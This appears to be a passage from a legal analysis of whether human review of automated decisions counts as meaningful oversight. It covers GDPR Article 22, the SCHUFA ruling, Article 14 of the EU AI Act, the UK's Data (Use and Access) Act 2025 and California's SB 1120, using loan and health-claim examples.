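The EU's data protection regulators ruled out much of that argument in guidelines they finished in 2018. They wrote that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight has to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider "all the relevant data".

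Explanation-only review will usually fail that last test. The lender's analyst reads "income below threshold" but never sees the second payslip, which is clearly relevant. An explanation could contain all the relevant data if the decision depended on one or two simple facts, such as whether an applicant is over 18. Even then, the reviewer would have to trust that the system had read the date of birth correctly. The guidelines show how regulators are likely to apply the law, but they don't bind the courts.

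If a review fails the test, the organisation must treat the decision as fully automated. The decision can still be legal if it meets one of the three conditions and the organisation provides the safeguards. A lender might be able to show that automated decisions are necessary for its loan contracts, use the short screen as an internal check, and give a proper human review to anyone who objects. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should then thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new from the applicant, so looking at the same short screen again would not be enough.

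Health data has stricter rules. A fully automated decision based on it needs the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, so a European insurer would find it hard to fully automate a system like PXDX.

Article 22 may change, because the European Commission has proposed rewriting it as part of a wider package, the Digital Omnibus. According to the campaign group EDRi (2026), the rewrite would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early text from the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change. The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance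 on Digital Omnibus*). The current article applies until they reach a deal.

### When a score decides in practice

The EU's Court of Justice considered a related problem in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated their credit score, the agency outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that lenders made the decisions.

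The court ruled that producing the score can be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had said that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges reasoned that the applicant would lose protection if the score didn't count as a decision, because SCHUFA would owe no explanation and the lender couldn't explain a calculation it had never seen.

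The judges did not rule on what a human reviewer must see, and the case involved two separate companies, so applying the ruling to a bank whose staff review the bank's own system is an interpretation, though a natural one. A reviewer who sees only the prediction and the explanation can hardly avoid drawing strongly on them, because the screen shows nothing else about the applicant.

An organisation would prove little in its defence by showing only how often its reviewers disagree with the system. Someone who rejects one decision in 20 at random disagrees as often as a perfect reviewer of a system that is right 95% of the time. Reviewers' ability to tell wrong decisions from right ones would be better evidence of real influence, but neither the court nor the regulators' guidelines require anyone to measure it.

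### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, passed in 2024, is the most detailed of these laws on what overseers must be able to do. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and it mainly governs how companies design them. People must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the system has to let them:

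- understand its abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and spot anomalies
- remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- interrupt it safely.

A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

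Article 14 does not explicitly require the overseer to see the case. An explanation-only screen with a "reject" button could meet most of the article's listed requirements as written. Reviewers can override any decision, training can remind them about automation bias, and the explanation may help them interpret the output. A company could also argue that someone other than the case reviewer monitors the system for anomalies, such as through audits.

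The counter-argument rests on the word "effectively". A reviewer may have the power to reverse the lender's 30 wrong denials, but the screens for those denials look the same as the screens for the other 170. If the explanation hides a whole class of errors, it is hard to see how the review is effective against them. Courts haven't settled what the word requires. A company that had measured its reviewers' catch rate could better defend its screen than one that had only given reviewers a button to reverse decisions.

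The Act is stricter about systems that use biometric data, such as a person's face, to identify them at a distance. Two people must normally verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers required this independent check for only one kind of system, which supports the narrower reading of Article 14, that effective oversight doesn't always mean checking each decision against the original evidence.

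The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the oversight rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that assess people for credit or jobs, is 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products such as medical devices follows a separate timetable.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

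The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK's post-Brexit version of the GDPR with four new articles. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging whether human involvement was meaningful, an organisation has to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using software to evaluate things about a person such as their finances or health.

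The Act puts the regulators' idea of meaningful involvement into law, but leaves out their sentence about relevant data. Explanation-only review could therefore pass or fail, depending on how courts and regulators read "meaningful". The Act's reference to profiling counts against such review when the system evaluates the person, because the reviewer sees only the result of that evaluation. Before the Act, the UK's data protection regulator advised that reviewers should consider all available input data and other factors besides the system's recommendation. If it keeps that view, most explanation-only reviews would fail in the UK too. Ministers can also specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

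The answer matters less in the UK than in the EU, because the UK now generally allows fully automated decisions with significant effects, as long as the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British lender could admit that its decisions are automated and provide those safeguards. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive information such as health data, so an insurer would have more reason to argue that its reviewers were meaningfully involved.

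### California tells the doctor what to consider

California passed SB 1120 in 2024, the year after the PXDX investigation, and it took effect in January 2025. It applies when a health plan or insurer uses an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" to review whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care for lack of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may make that decision, and they must do so by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history "as applicable", and the patient's individual circumstances.

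Of the five legal sources, this is the clearest about what the reviewer must consider. A screen reading "deny: procedure doesn't match diagnosis" would not satisfy it, because the screen contains neither the provider's reasons nor anything about the patient beyond a code. The information that Cigna says its doctors reviewed would probably also fall short. An insurer could argue that the history wasn't applicable to a routine blood test, but it would still have to show that the doctor had considered the patient's circumstances.

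The law is harder to apply when the doctor sees only a language model's summary of the patient's history, the provider's recommendation and the reasons for a proposed denial. It doesn't explicitly require the doctor to read the original record. An insurer might argue that a doctor who reads a good summary has reviewed the history. A patient could reply that the doctor has reviewed only the software's account of it, and that if the summary omitted the bone pain, the software would in effect be making the decision. The patient's reading fits the purpose of the law better, but the wording doesn't rule out the insurer's.

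SB 1120 also requires the software to base its output on the patient's own clinical information where that applies, and bars it from relying solely on data about a group of patients. The insurer must periodically review how the software performs, and regulators can inspect it. These requirements could expose a bad matching rule even if no doctor noticed a problem.

The patients in *Kisting-Leung* rely on an older part of the same California code, which already allowed only licensed professionals to issue denials on medical grounds. Cigna could answer that its medical directors were licensed and signed the denials. SB 1120 makes that answer much weaker for new claims, because a signature alone doesn't show that the doctor considered the patient's history.

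### Which decisions the rules reach

Each law covers only some decisions, so the same review screen could be lawful for one decision and unlawful for another. The table applies the laws to three examples, assuming each decision is made where the relevant law applies.

| Law | Declining the camera order | Refusing the loan over an unread payslip | Refusing a health claim with a matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|
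| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not covered, since losing one order is rarely a significant effect | Covered | Probably covered, with stricter rules for health data |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Probably not covered, since payment fraud isn't on the high-risk list | Probably covered from December 2027 | Probably not covered |
| UK data protection law | Probably not covered | Covered | Probably covered, with stricter rules for health data |
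| SB 1120 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if California regulates the plan |

The AI Act probably doesn't cover the health claim, for two reasons. Its definition of AI isn't meant to include software that only carries out rules written by people, and Muney described PXDX that way. Its high-risk list includes AI that sets prices or assesses risk for health insurance, but not AI used in a private insurer's decisions on individual claims. The first problem doesn't arise under the GDPR, which refers to "automated processing", a term that covers a simple list as well as a neural network.

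SB 1120 has a different gap. Federal law largely prevents states from applying their insurance rules to employers that pay for their workers' care themselves, even when a company such as Cigna runs the plan. For those workers, the wording of the plan may matter more than the California statute, as it did in Drozd's ruling.

Cigna has described PXDX as "not powered by AI or an algorithm". That description could help the company under a law that covers only AI, but it would make little difference under SB 1120, which also covers any "other software tool". The statute applies to reviews after treatment too, so Cigna's point that PXDX never stopped anyone from getting care would not exempt such a system.
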